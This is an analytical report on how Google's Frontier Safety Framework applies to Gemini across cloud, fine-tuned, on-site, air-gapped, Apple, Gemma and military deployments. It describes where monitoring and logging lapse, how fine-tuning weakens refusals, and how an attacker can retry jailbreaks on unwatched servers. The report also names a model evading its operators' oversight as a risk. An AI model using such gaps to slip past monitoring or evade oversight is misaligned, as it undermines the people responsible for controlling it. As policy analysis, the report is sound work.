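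Google and the organization using the model both carry out user verification, one of the Framework's deployment mitigations. Google checks the organization, including its security history and record of ethical conduct, before approving its access. The organization must then authenticate each user with a phishing-resistant method, limit access to its internal security teams, and track what employees do with the model. It may not share or resell access.

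The model then keeps its capabilities, but far fewer people can use them. This is sensible for cyber defense, where a model that refuses to discuss attacks isn't much use. It also means that Google has to trust its partners, since a strong login stops a thief with a stolen password but not a malicious employee with a valid account. By default, Google's staff also can't read the logs of Argon's cyber version if the partner has a master agreement. Google therefore has the least human oversight of some large customers that use the version with the fewest refusals. The log restriction is reasonable because the logs may describe unfixed flaws, and each extra reader increases the risk of a leak.

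TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program* criticizes the selection process. Google alone decides who gets in, no authority reviews its choices, and rejected applicants have no formal appeal. The article raises the concern that small towns, hospitals and mid-sized firms are left with weaker tools while better-connected organizations fix their flaws first.

Google's partial answer is CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs software flaws. Any Cloud customer, including a small hospital, can use it with the public Gemini models. CodeMender also tests whether a flaw is real by writing small scripts that exploit it. Ordinary customers can therefore already get some offensive help from Gemini, though CodeMender is meant for use on their own code.

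### Finding the person behind a prompt

Many Cloud customers resell Gemini or build it into an app that other people use. If one of those people asks for help with a cyber attack, Google sees a request from the app's developer. Google has a reason to hesitate before closing the developer's account, because that would cut off everyone who uses the app.

On 11 November Google introduced end-user safety identifiers to deal with this. The developer labels each request with an anonymous code for the user who made it, so Google can trace violations to one code. The developer knows whose code it is and can block that person, while the other users keep their access.

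The identifiers are a useful addition to account enforcement, but Google says only that developers "can" use them. A developer who doesn't use them risks losing the whole project. A banned user may also return under a new account, or move to another app where their identifier is different. Google announced the feature for two standard ways of calling Gemini and for its Veo video model. It did not mention the Interactions API, which developers can also use to run the Gemini 4 models.

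### Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta models

Google Cloud also sells models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai. Like Claude, these models fall outside the Framework.

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, in place by 6 June 2026, changes the terms of the customer's existing agreement for models that Google designates as "Advanced AI". These include every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. If the customer is a reseller, the same terms cover its resale of the models.

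Under these terms, Google logs all prompts and responses and keeps them for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer run automated checks, and Google employees may read what the checks flag. Anthropic also requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share the data with it. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models to customers they approve.

Under Google's terms for its rivals' models, customers with a master agreement are not automatically exempt. A large bank therefore gets closer human scrutiny when it uses Claude Fable than when it uses Gemini 4 Neon, even though Google has promised to manage severe risks only from Gemini. Google had these terms in place months before it added comparable ones for its own models, probably in part because the rivals insisted.

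Anthropic's version of Fairwind on the platform is the Cyber Verification Program. Verified organizations can use certain Claude Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work without the usual dual-use restrictions. Only this use of those models counts as Advanced AI.

Grok, DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM and Meta's Muse models are not on the Advanced AI list. The other two categories on the monitoring page are for Google's own models, so customers can't learn from the page how closely Google monitors these four. As for testing, Meta and xAI have published safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. DeepSeek has no comparably well-known policy.

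### Four customers

The table applies these rules to four imaginary companies. For the bank, it assumes that Neon is a Google Frontier Model, as the release notes state.

| Customer and model | What Google may log | Who may examine it | Published opt-out | Does the Framework cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up on standard terms, using Gemini 3.7 Flash | Prompts, after a classifier finds suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Authorized Google employees | None in the November rules | Yes |
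| Bank on a master agreement, using Gemini 4 Neon | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Software only, by default | None | Yes |
| Security firm in Fairwind on standard terms, using Argon Cyber Permissive | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Software, plus Google employees for flagged prompts | None | Yes |
| Firm using Claude Fable 5 through Google | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Google's and Anthropic's software, plus Google employees for flagged prompts | Only if Anthropic offers and approves it | No |

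Suppose someone at each company asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. Gemini should refuse at both the start-up and the bank. If a classifier flags the request at the start-up, a Google employee may read it and contact the start-up, which can block the user if it can identify them. At the bank, software may detect repeated attempts, but nobody at Google reads the conversation by default. At the firm using Claude, the first defense is Anthropic's training, and if Anthropic misjudged what the model could do, no Google test under the Framework would catch the mistake.

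The security firm is the hardest case because its request may be legitimate. Hospitals hire such firms to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. A malicious request may be worded identically, so Google has to rely on its background check and on the firm's supervision of the employee who typed the prompt.

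## What happens when a customer fine-tunes Gemini or turns down its safety filters?

Turning down Gemini's adjustable safety filters has little effect on the risks the Framework covers, because those filters mostly deal with ordinary content such as harassment. On recent models, they are off by default. Fine-tuning, which means training Gemini further on the customer's own examples, matters more. It can weaken the model's refusals, and the Framework doesn't make clear whether anyone has to test the fine-tuned model.

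### The layers of protection

Gemini has four main layers of protection on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

| Layer | What it does | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline some requests | Fine-tuning may weaken it |
| Adjustable filters | Block responses in four categories of harmful content | The threshold for each category |
| Fixed filters | Block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data | Nothing |
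| Monitoring | Looks for abuse, which can lead Google to cut off access | Depends on the contract and the model |

Gemini's safety filters are separate from the model. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks a response deletes the text and gives the model no feedback. Someone who gets Gemini to answer a forbidden question with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) still has to get the answer past any filter that is switched on. Google therefore considers the adjustable filters robust against jailbreaks.

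Google Cloud warns in *Safety (Responsible AI)* that "motivated attackers may still succeed" against Gemini's default protection, which comes from the model's own training. It recommends the default settings for workflows where nobody expects malicious input, a description that hardly fits a chatbot open to the public. Where customers expect attacks, Google suggests adding the adjustable filters, written instructions to the model, a tool that removes sensitive data, and a second Gemini model to check inputs and outputs. The customer decides whether to use any of these.

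The fixed filters are narrow. The two guides describe them slightly differently, with one listing personal data and the other copyrighted text, but neither includes weapons or hacking. Google wrote the filter guide before it released Gemini 4, so it may have since added filters for the newer models. For the older models, the guide lists no filter that both covers the Framework's domains and stays on whatever the customer does.

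### Categories, thresholds and defaults

Customers can adjust four categories:

- **Hate speech:** negative or harmful comments about someone's identity or protected attributes.
- **Harassment:** threatening, bullying or abusive comments aimed at another person.
- **Sexually explicit:** references to sexual acts, or other lewd content.
- **Dangerous content:** text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities.

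For each category, the filter gives a response two scores between 0 and 1. The probability score is how likely the response is to be harmful in that way, and the severity score is how harmful it might be. The filter then sorts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Block low and above | Responses scored low, medium or high |
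| Block medium and above | Responses scored medium or high |
| Block only high | Responses scored high |
| Off | Nothing, and the customer gets no scores |
| Block none | Nothing, but the customer still gets the scores |

By default, the API blocks a response if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. Google's sample output includes a response with a high probability score for dangerous content (0.95) but a medium severity score (0.43). Even the "block only high" setting would block it.

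Customers who use Google Cloud's web console instead of the API get a cruder filter that ignores severity. The API's default method can catch a response that is probably harmless but would be very harmful if the filter had misjudged it. The console's filter cannot, so it is poorly suited to severe risks.

The default filter setting has been "off" since Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter guide's list of settings, its description of the console, and a separate Google Cloud security article all give "off" as the default. One code sample in the guide still gives "block medium and above", but this is probably left over from older models.

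Customers need no special permission to set the filters to "off", but Google restricts "block none" to certain users on generally available models. This is strange, since neither setting blocks anything and "block none" at least gives the customer scores it can use to build its own filter. A customer that Google refuses can still choose "off", but it won't get the scores.

Google also doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released. If people find a new way to get dangerous text past the filter on 3.8 Flash, the customer may have to wait for a later model to get a better filter.

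### Whether these filters matter to the Framework

Three of the four filter categories have nothing to do with the Framework. In a demonstration, Google tells Gemini to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. At the strictest settings, the filter blocks the reply as harassment. A company that turns this filter off for a comedy app doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

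The "dangerous content" filter category overlaps with the Framework. Instructions for a biological weapon or a cyber attack would enable a harmful activity, so the filter should catch some of them. But the filter scores the text of one response, while a CCL depends on how much help the model adds. The filter might therefore pass a dry, accurate answer about laboratory technique that gives an attacker information they lacked.

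The filters do not help in the other two domains. Large-scale manipulation can consist of polite, plausible messages, and a model can evade its operators' oversight without writing anything offensive.

So the filter setting matters a little for CBRN and cyber misuse and hardly at all for other risks. Because the filters are off by default, Google would be unwise to rely on them when judging whether a model at a CCL is safe to offer through Cloud.

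### How a customer fine-tunes Gemini

An insurer might want Gemini to sort claims into the company's own categories. It could write long instructions for every request, or it could use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of correct answers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* sets out the process, which for the insurer would go roughly like this:

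1. The insurer prepares a file of past claims, each with the right category. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.
2. It uploads the file to its own storage on Google Cloud and picks a Gemini model.
3. It chooses how many times training should run through the examples and how large the add-on should be, or accepts Google's defaults.
4. Google's service trains the add-on, known as an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters. The original Gemini weights stay as they were.
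5. The tuned model appears in the insurer's Google Cloud project, with an address to which the insurer's software can send claims.

The insurer controls who in the company may use the tuned model, but it receives an address for sending requests to the model rather than a copy of Gemini. Google runs the model, so it can still cut off access. When the insurer sends a claim, the model uses both the adapter and the original weights to produce the answer.

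Google Cloud offers two other methods. In preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, Gemini generates many answers to each prompt, a scoring function that the customer has chosen or written rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can combine up to 16 scoring functions and may need only a few dozen prompts. In June 2026, Google offered this method only for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

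Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October 2026, and added 3.8 Flash on 20 November. It had not announced tuning for any Gemini 4 model in its release notes by 23 November.

Google may be withholding tuning of Gemini 4 for safety reasons, but the delay is too short to prove it. Customers could not tune 3.8 Flash until 11 weeks after its general release, and by 23 November Argon had been generally available for less than six weeks.

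### Tuning can weaken refusals

Models learn to refuse requests through further training, so more training can weaken those refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this with Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Harmful training data weakened the models' refusals most, but ordinary data also weakened them. The insurer could therefore weaken Gemini's refusals without meaning to.

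The study is good evidence that the problem exists, but those models are old and neither is a Gemini model, so it is a poor guide to how large the problem is in 3.8 Flash.

In its safety guides, Google recommends using several layers of protection. The filters work independently of the model, so tuning shouldn't affect them, and Google advises customers to keep evaluating their systems, including through red teaming. This approach is reasonable for harassment or child abuse material but weaker for biological weapons, because the fixed filters don't cover them and the relevant adjustable filter is off by default. That leaves monitoring, but for large customers on a master agreement, Google by default keeps no abuse logs of what people ask 3.8 Flash.

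Google has a stronger reply in the Framework, because the CCLs apply to a model without its safeguards. If 3.8 Flash isn't capable enough to reach one, a customer who removes its refusals still has a model that can't add much to a severe attack. Google judged 3.8 Flash unlikely to reach any CCL, based on its test of 3.7 Flash. If that judgment is right, weaker refusals are mainly a problem for Google's other policies.

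The same reply would not work for Argon. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching two CCLs, so its refusals are part of the case for releasing it. Before letting customers fine-tune Argon, Google would need to show that the remaining safeguards were enough for a version that refused much less.

### Is a customer's tuned model a "version"?

Tuning can also make a model more capable, and the reply about CCLs doesn't cover that. Most customers' tuning won't add much capability. Google recommends supervised fine-tuning for fairly simple jobs, such as classifying text, and an insurer that tunes Gemini on its claims won't make it better at biology. But Google also describes the method as teaching the model "a new skill", and it promotes reinforcement learning fine-tuning as a way to improve reasoning. A drug company could score Gemini's proposals against years of unpublished laboratory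 results, and might end up with a model better at planning experiments than the one Google assessed.

The usual retest rule would apply if Google's own staff had trained that model from a frontier Gemini, but the Framework doesn't mention versions that customers train.

The Framework's definition of a version seems to include models that customers fine-tune, since Gemini with a small adapter comes from the same foundational training run as the original. The definition doesn't depend on who paid for the later training or chose the examples.

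The drug company's tuned model is at least mostly a Google model, because Google supplies the original weights, trains the adapter on its own machines and runs the finished product. Google could object that the Framework is about "our models" and that this one belongs to the drug company. Google's tuning guide calls the result a "new model", but that wouldn't help Google's case, since a new frontier model needs the full test rather than the lighter check.

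The better reading of the framework is that a tuned model counts as a version of the original, and that Google must run the lighter check on it if the original is a frontier model. Whether 3.5 Flash or 3.8 Flash is a frontier model is debatable.

The testing that Google describes to customers is limited. A customer can have the platform evaluate the tuned model automatically when training ends, but this is optional, and the example in the guide scores the model's fluency. Google may run safety checks that the guide doesn't describe. But it would struggle to seriously test every customer's model for dangerous capabilities, and a bank or a drug company might not want Google to examine what it had taught the model.

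A more practical approach would be for Google to tune a model in the ways most likely to cause trouble, and run the full test on the result, before letting customers tune it. One test would cover the insurer and thousands of customers like it. This would fit the Framework's aim of assessing the systems that people are likely to build with a model. It would still miss a customer with unusual data, such as the drug company, so Google would need to limit how far a customer could tune a model before someone reviewed the result.

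Google should also count tuning rounds together, as it does with updates to its own models, because each round might look trivial by itself. Customers can tune a model they have already tuned, and can add reinforcement learning on top of supervised fine-tuning.

### When European law treats the customer as the provider

The EU's AI Act places a model developer's legal duties on the model's "provider", which can include a company that modifies someone else's model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission wrote that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

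A customer usually won't know how much computing Google used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23.

No ordinary customer will come close to the higher figure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (about three-quarters of a word). Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, so the table assumes 100 billion parameters in use at a time, and one pass through the data. The table's upper limits are based on the ones Google Cloud listed in December 2025 for tuning its 2.5 Flash models.

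| Training data | Tokens | Calculations | Fraction of the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each | 500,000 | 3 × 10^17 | 1 in 11 million |
| Largest text file allowed (1 gigabyte) | About 250 million | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 300,000 examples with images, audio or video, all at maximum length | About 39 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1 in 140 |

The insurer would be in the first row. Even if the estimate of Gemini's size were ten times too low, the insurer would still be below the threshold by a factor of more than a million. At the time, the Commission expected few modifications to qualify. A company that exceeded the threshold would take on duties only for its modification, and Google would remain responsible for the original model.

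The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a sensible measure of whether someone has built what amounts to a different model, because large gains in general ability usually take a lot of training. But even a run small enough for the first row can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so computing is a poor measure of whether the model still refuses them. A customer can therefore undo some of Google's safety training without counting as the provider of the resulting model.

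## What happens when Gemini runs on machines Google does not control?

The Framework still covers a frontier Gemini model that runs on someone else's machines, but many of the safeguards it relies on weaken or disappear. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Google may no longer be able to see what people ask, cut off a user or fix a weakness quickly, and it may have to trust another organization to guard the weights.

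Gemini technology leaves Google's control in three main ways. Companies install Gemini in their own data centers, Apple uses it to build models of its own, and anyone can download Gemma, Google's family of open models.

### Gemini in a customer's data center

Google Distributed Cloud lets an organization run Google's cloud software, including Gemini, on its own premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms. In the connected form, Google manages the software on hardware the customer owns. The air-gapped form is fully disconnected and runs on hardware Google supplies. Buyers include governments and companies such as Samsung SDS, which uses on-site Gemini to analyze factory sensor data and predict when machines will need maintenance.

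In August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped form and opened a preview on the connected form. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2026, Sambi announced a preview of "the latest Gemini Flash models" for connected customers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without naming them. Google Cloud's *How it works*, a guide to the connected service, lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash. It specifies an older Nvidia chip, so it may describe a different setup from the April preview.

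The Gemini 2.5 models are much less capable than Gemini 4 Argon, which makes it less worrying that they run where Google cannot monitor them. But 2.5 Pro already crossed the alert threshold for cyber, so newer models may need the safeguards that on-site use removes.

### How the connected form protects the weights

With the connected form, Google puts Gemini's weights on a server that the customer owns and keeps in its own building. The customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia chips and gives Google its identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

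The main protection is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts the memory a program is using so that even the person running the machine can't read it. Gemini runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory is encrypted this way. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes it as protecting both the model's weights and the customer's prompts while they are in use. NVIDIA makes the same claims for its Blackwell chips.

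The server also has to keep sending Google evidence that it is running approved software, a process called remote attestation. If the connection drops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. So if a customer unplugged the network cable to tamper with the server, Gemini would soon stop running.

This arrangement probably lets Google shut down Gemini on a server whose owner has abused it, since Google could stop approving the server. But the guide doesn't describe any prompts or answers going to Google, and the encryption is there partly to keep them private, so Google might learn of the misuse only if someone reported it.

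Confidential computing also has limits, especially against someone with physical access to the machine and months to work on it. Apple uses the same kind of technology, but its paper *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says it does not rely on that technology alone. The paper mentions side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Apple therefore keeps a permanent record of every Google Cloud machine it uses, and for the most sensitive components it bases its software checks on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Google's guide to the on-site service mentions only Intel's attestation system, though Google may do more than the guide describes.

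### Behind an air gap

Google can't verify anything about an air-gapped system over the internet, so it can't shut the system off remotely. SiliconANGLE reported that Distributed Cloud supports confidential computing on ordinary processors and AI chips. An air-gapped server may therefore also encrypt Gemini's memory, but its software has to be checked on site. Supplying the hardware gives Google more control over what is delivered, but Google has much less control over what happens to it after delivery.

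Updates reach air-gapped machines slowly. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive and carries it in. They then verify the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, to make sure nothing changed on the way. Gemini updates presumably arrive the same way. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, Google can start fixing its hosted models at once, but the air-gapped copy stays vulnerable until the customer installs a newer version.

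There may still be good records of what people ask. Sambi describes a gateway for on-site models that logs every request, but the logs are for the customer. A careful company might supervise its staff better than Google could, because it knows their jobs and can talk to them. But the logs are useless if the people who run the system are the ones misusing it.

Another vendor may be involved. Cirrascale, for instance, offers Gemini on customers' own infrastructure, either connected or air-gapped, together with its platform for running AI models. Google may then have to rely on both the vendor and the customer to keep the system secure.

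### What Security Level 2+ would ask of a customer

Security Level 2+, Google's recommendation for the three misuse CCLs, starts from RAND's level 2, which should stop professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt. The "plus" adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced groups that are not states. Google gives examples of the extra measures:

- a team dedicated to insider risk
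- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- a review of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- mock attacks that imitate skilled, well-funded opponents
- a search for intruders and a response to incidents around the clock.

The level "may" include these measures, and Google follows RAND's goals rather than its concrete benchmarks, so an inspector would have no fixed checklist to use at a customer's site.

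It is also unclear who would have to meet the standard. The people with sensitive access in Google's data centers answer to Google, but an administrator who can open the server cabinet at a customer's site works for someone else, and the Framework doesn't say who should check that person's background. Google considers the risk of insider misuse low enough that its normal background checks and access restrictions are sufficient. That may be right for its own employees, but it doesn't automatically extend to a customer's employees.

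Google Cloud's introductory guides to the connected and air-gapped systems don't mention Security Level 2+. The closest public evidence is Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which reports that an American defense agency provisionally authorized the air-gapped services at Impact Level 6. This demanding standard for systems that handle secret information probably overlaps with Security Level 2+ in areas such as physical access. But it is meant to protect the government's data rather than Google's weights, and the authorization is little evidence of how secure a private company's server room is.

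For now, the gap mostly concerns future models. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, and it is stronger than the 2.5 models, so the recommendation almost certainly doesn't cover the 2.5 models. The gap would matter immediately if Google offered on-site use of a model that had reached a CCL.

### Apple's models

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Apple's next AI models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). In June, Apple introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple devices, and two run on Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests too hard for a phone. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and agentic tasks on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud.

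Accounts differ on how much of Gemini Apple's models contain. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, as saying that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had refined four of its five models using the outputs of frontier Gemini models, which is a form of distillation. The Next Web describes a closer connection, reporting that the new Siri runs on a custom 1.2-trillion-parameter model built on Gemini technology.

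These accounts are compatible if Google helped make a model that no other customer gets. Apple says all its new models shared "a common initial foundation", but it does not say whether that foundation came from Gemini.

The Framework's coverage depends on how Apple used Gemini. If Apple trained its own models and used Gemini only to supply example answers, the Framework covers the Gemini model but not the Apple models trained on its answers. If Cloud Pro started from Gemini's weights, there is a good case that it is a version of a Google model, and handing it to Apple was an external deployment.

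The question matters most for Cloud Pro. Subramanya called its quality "similar to Gemini frontier models", so it could have some of the same dangerous capabilities. In its June article, Apple describes safety training, separate guardrail models for different languages, and red teaming by native speakers, but doesn't mention the Framework or report any test of whether the models could help with a biological or cyber attack. Apple may have run such tests privately, and it promised a fuller technical report.

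Apple is clearly the company that applies the safeguards. It controls all the Private Cloud Compute software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. This is true even for Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's data centers. Google Cloud supplies the servers and security chips and helped write some of the underlying software, but Apple's design is meant to prevent anyone from looking at users' requests while the system runs. When Apple announced the arrangement, it said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

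Apple's privacy promise makes some misuse harder to detect. The system doesn't keep requests after answering them, so neither Apple nor Google can search a month of logs for an attacker who has split a dangerous job into many innocent-looking questions. Apple can still block individual requests as they arrive and fix a weakness for all users at once.

### Gemma and the open-release clause

Google publishes Gemma's weights, so users can run the model on their own computers and train away its refusals. Google can publish a safer version later, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have.

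The Framework probably doesn't require Google to test Gemma. In its index of model cards, Google DeepMind calls the family "lightweight", which suggests it falls well short of the best Gemini models and is not at the frontier. The card for Gemma 4 is dated 2 April 2026, so Google released the model about two weeks before introducing the lower levels (TCLs).

Google has sometimes tested Gemma for severe risks anyway. When it launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that the model's better scientific abilities had prompted tests of whether people could misuse it to create harmful substances, and that the results indicated a low risk. Google was sensible to choose to run these tests, but tests this important should not be optional for a model it can never withdraw.

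If a Gemma model reached a misuse CCL, Google could release it only if safeguards on its use brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level and the security of its weights was adequate. Publishing the weights fails any ordinary test of security, but the open-release clause lets Google go ahead if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Read carefully, this clause relaxes only the condition on security. Google would still have to show that the risk of misuse was acceptable, and it could hardly rely on refusals that users can remove. It would need some other reason, such as evidence that people rarely attempt that kind of attack or that another company's model already offers the same help.

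Comparing Gemma with other companies' models could lead Google to release a dangerous model. If an equally capable open model is already available, a new Gemma may add little risk. But the Framework allows Google to compare its model with any publicly deployed rival, including one that runs only on the rival's servers. A company can tighten the filters on a hosted model after release, whereas Google can't do the same for copies of Gemma that people have downloaded. Google should therefore compare open models only with other open models.

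The clause also covers the CCLs on AI research, for which Google recommends its highest security levels. Taken literally, it would let Google publish a model that could replace a team of its own AI researchers, if Google also found the remaining risk acceptable. This is hard to imagine, since Google writes that unrestricted access to such a model "could be catastrophic". But the Framework gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks, and doesn't require Google to publish its reasoning.

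### Which safeguards survive

The table covers most of the deployment mitigations that Google lists in the Framework, along with protection of the weights.

| Safeguard | Connected Gemini | Air-gapped Gemini | Apple's models | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Comes with the model | Comes with the model | Apple does its own | Users can remove it |
| Monitoring | Customer can keep logs | Customer can keep logs | Apple can filter requests but does not store them | None by Google |
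| Cutting off access | Google could probably stop the server | Google can't do it remotely | Up to Apple | Impossible after download |
| Fixing jailbreaks | Google manages the updates | Customer carries updates in | Up to Apple | Old copies remain in use |
| Verifying users | Customer's job, once Google accepts the customer | Customer's job, once Google accepts the customer | Up to Apple | None |
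| Protecting the weights | Encrypted memory and remote checks | Google-supplied hardware, possibly with encrypted memory | Up to Apple, with help from Google and Nvidia for Cloud Pro | None |

Google's list also includes bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. They can reveal flaws in any of these models, but they make people safer only where a fix can reach the copy in use.

### When private use isn't low-risk

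Google writes in the Framework that small, private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. This is often true. A manufacturer that gives Gemini to 200 engineers is unlikely to employ someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and it knows who each user is.

Having few users makes it less likely that one of them is dangerous, but it doesn't limit what a dangerous user can do, and without supervision that person can keep trying. Suppose that each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If Google closes the account after 20 attempts, the attacker has about a 2 per cent chance of success. On an air-gapped server where nobody reads the logs, the attacker could make 1,000 attempts and have about a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure would do better than these figures suggest.

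Theft is another problem, because a deployment is no longer small or private if someone steals the weights from a private site and posts them online.

The Framework's glossary nevertheless defines a "low-risk" external deployment as a small, private release to particular groups or organizations, and doesn't mention whether Google can monitor it. An air-gapped sale to one company seems to fit that definition. As with trusted testers, Google couldn't skip the full test on that basis alone. The Framework also allows reviewers to consider how likely someone is to bypass or disable the safeguards.

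A safety case that depends on monitoring and closing accounts doesn't work for an air-gapped deployment, where Google can do neither. Google should therefore assess such a deployment separately, even if it has already approved the same model for its own servers. It could offer only older, weaker models on site, or require customers to keep logs and let an independent inspector read them.

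## Are governments and armed forces covered?

The Framework has no exception for governments. A ministry or an army is outside Google, so giving it a frontier Gemini model is an external deployment, and the usual rules on testing and accepting risk apply. But Google's contract with the Pentagon reportedly gives the company little control over how the military uses Gemini. The Framework also doesn't make clear whether harm that a government causes lawfully counts as misuse.

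### What Google supplies, and on what terms

US federal agencies can buy Gemini for Government, a public-sector edition of Google's AI services. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced the arrangement in August 2025.

Google's general terms for public bodies that buy through a reseller prohibit "High Risk Activities", meaning uses, such as making or operating weapons, that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage. Customers must promptly tell Google about any unauthorized use they discover. The terms don't mention Gemini, and an agency may have negotiated different ones. Because the general terms are a form of master agreement, Google probably keeps no abuse logs for these agencies by default, as with other customers on such agreements.

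The US armed forces can use Gemini on GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform that the Pentagon set up in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, counted more than 1.3 million users in the first five months, who had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Those figures are for the whole platform, not Gemini alone.

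The terms for this unclassified work are known only secondhand. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote to colleagues in February, citing press reports, that Google had apparently agreed to "all lawful purposes" and removed some restrictions from the model. He reproduces the message in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named Google that Friday as one of eight companies with such agreements. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon didn't say in its announcement which Gemini models it will use.

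It does confirm that the companies' AI is for "lawful operational use". Most of the other known terms come from press reports, many of which rely on The Information, a technology news site. 9to5Google's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’* shows that The Information attributed the central phrase to one unnamed person. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also cites an unnamed source, possibly the same person. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the part that says Google has no veto.

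| Reported term | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" | Unnamed sources; the official announcement has similar wording |
| Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Press quotations; a Google spokesperson stated a similar commitment to Axios |
| Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions | Quotation in eWeek; Turner made the same point publicly while at Google |
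| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | The Information; Turner again made the same point |

Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say the contract wording "should not be used for" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

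Outside the United States, the best-known case is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to Israel. Google has maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project supplies Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers with AI tools. Both could be true, because an army also uses computers for payroll and logistics. Neither article shows that Israeli forces use a frontier Gemini model. If they do, the Framework covers that model but not the storage or older AI tools that come with it.

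### Limits on purpose and limits on capability

Most of the public argument has been about what Google's AI is used for, particularly weapons and surveillance. Google sets limits on use in its AI Principles, acceptable use policies and contracts. The Framework addresses what models can do, and it doesn't ban any line of work.

Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google removed the pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025, the same month it published version 2.0 of the Framework. The Framework had never contained the pledge, so removing it didn't change the Framework's commitments.

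Google still turns down some military work because of its purpose. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. A model far below every CCL could still turn spoken orders into drone commands, so Google would have had no reason under the Framework to withdraw.

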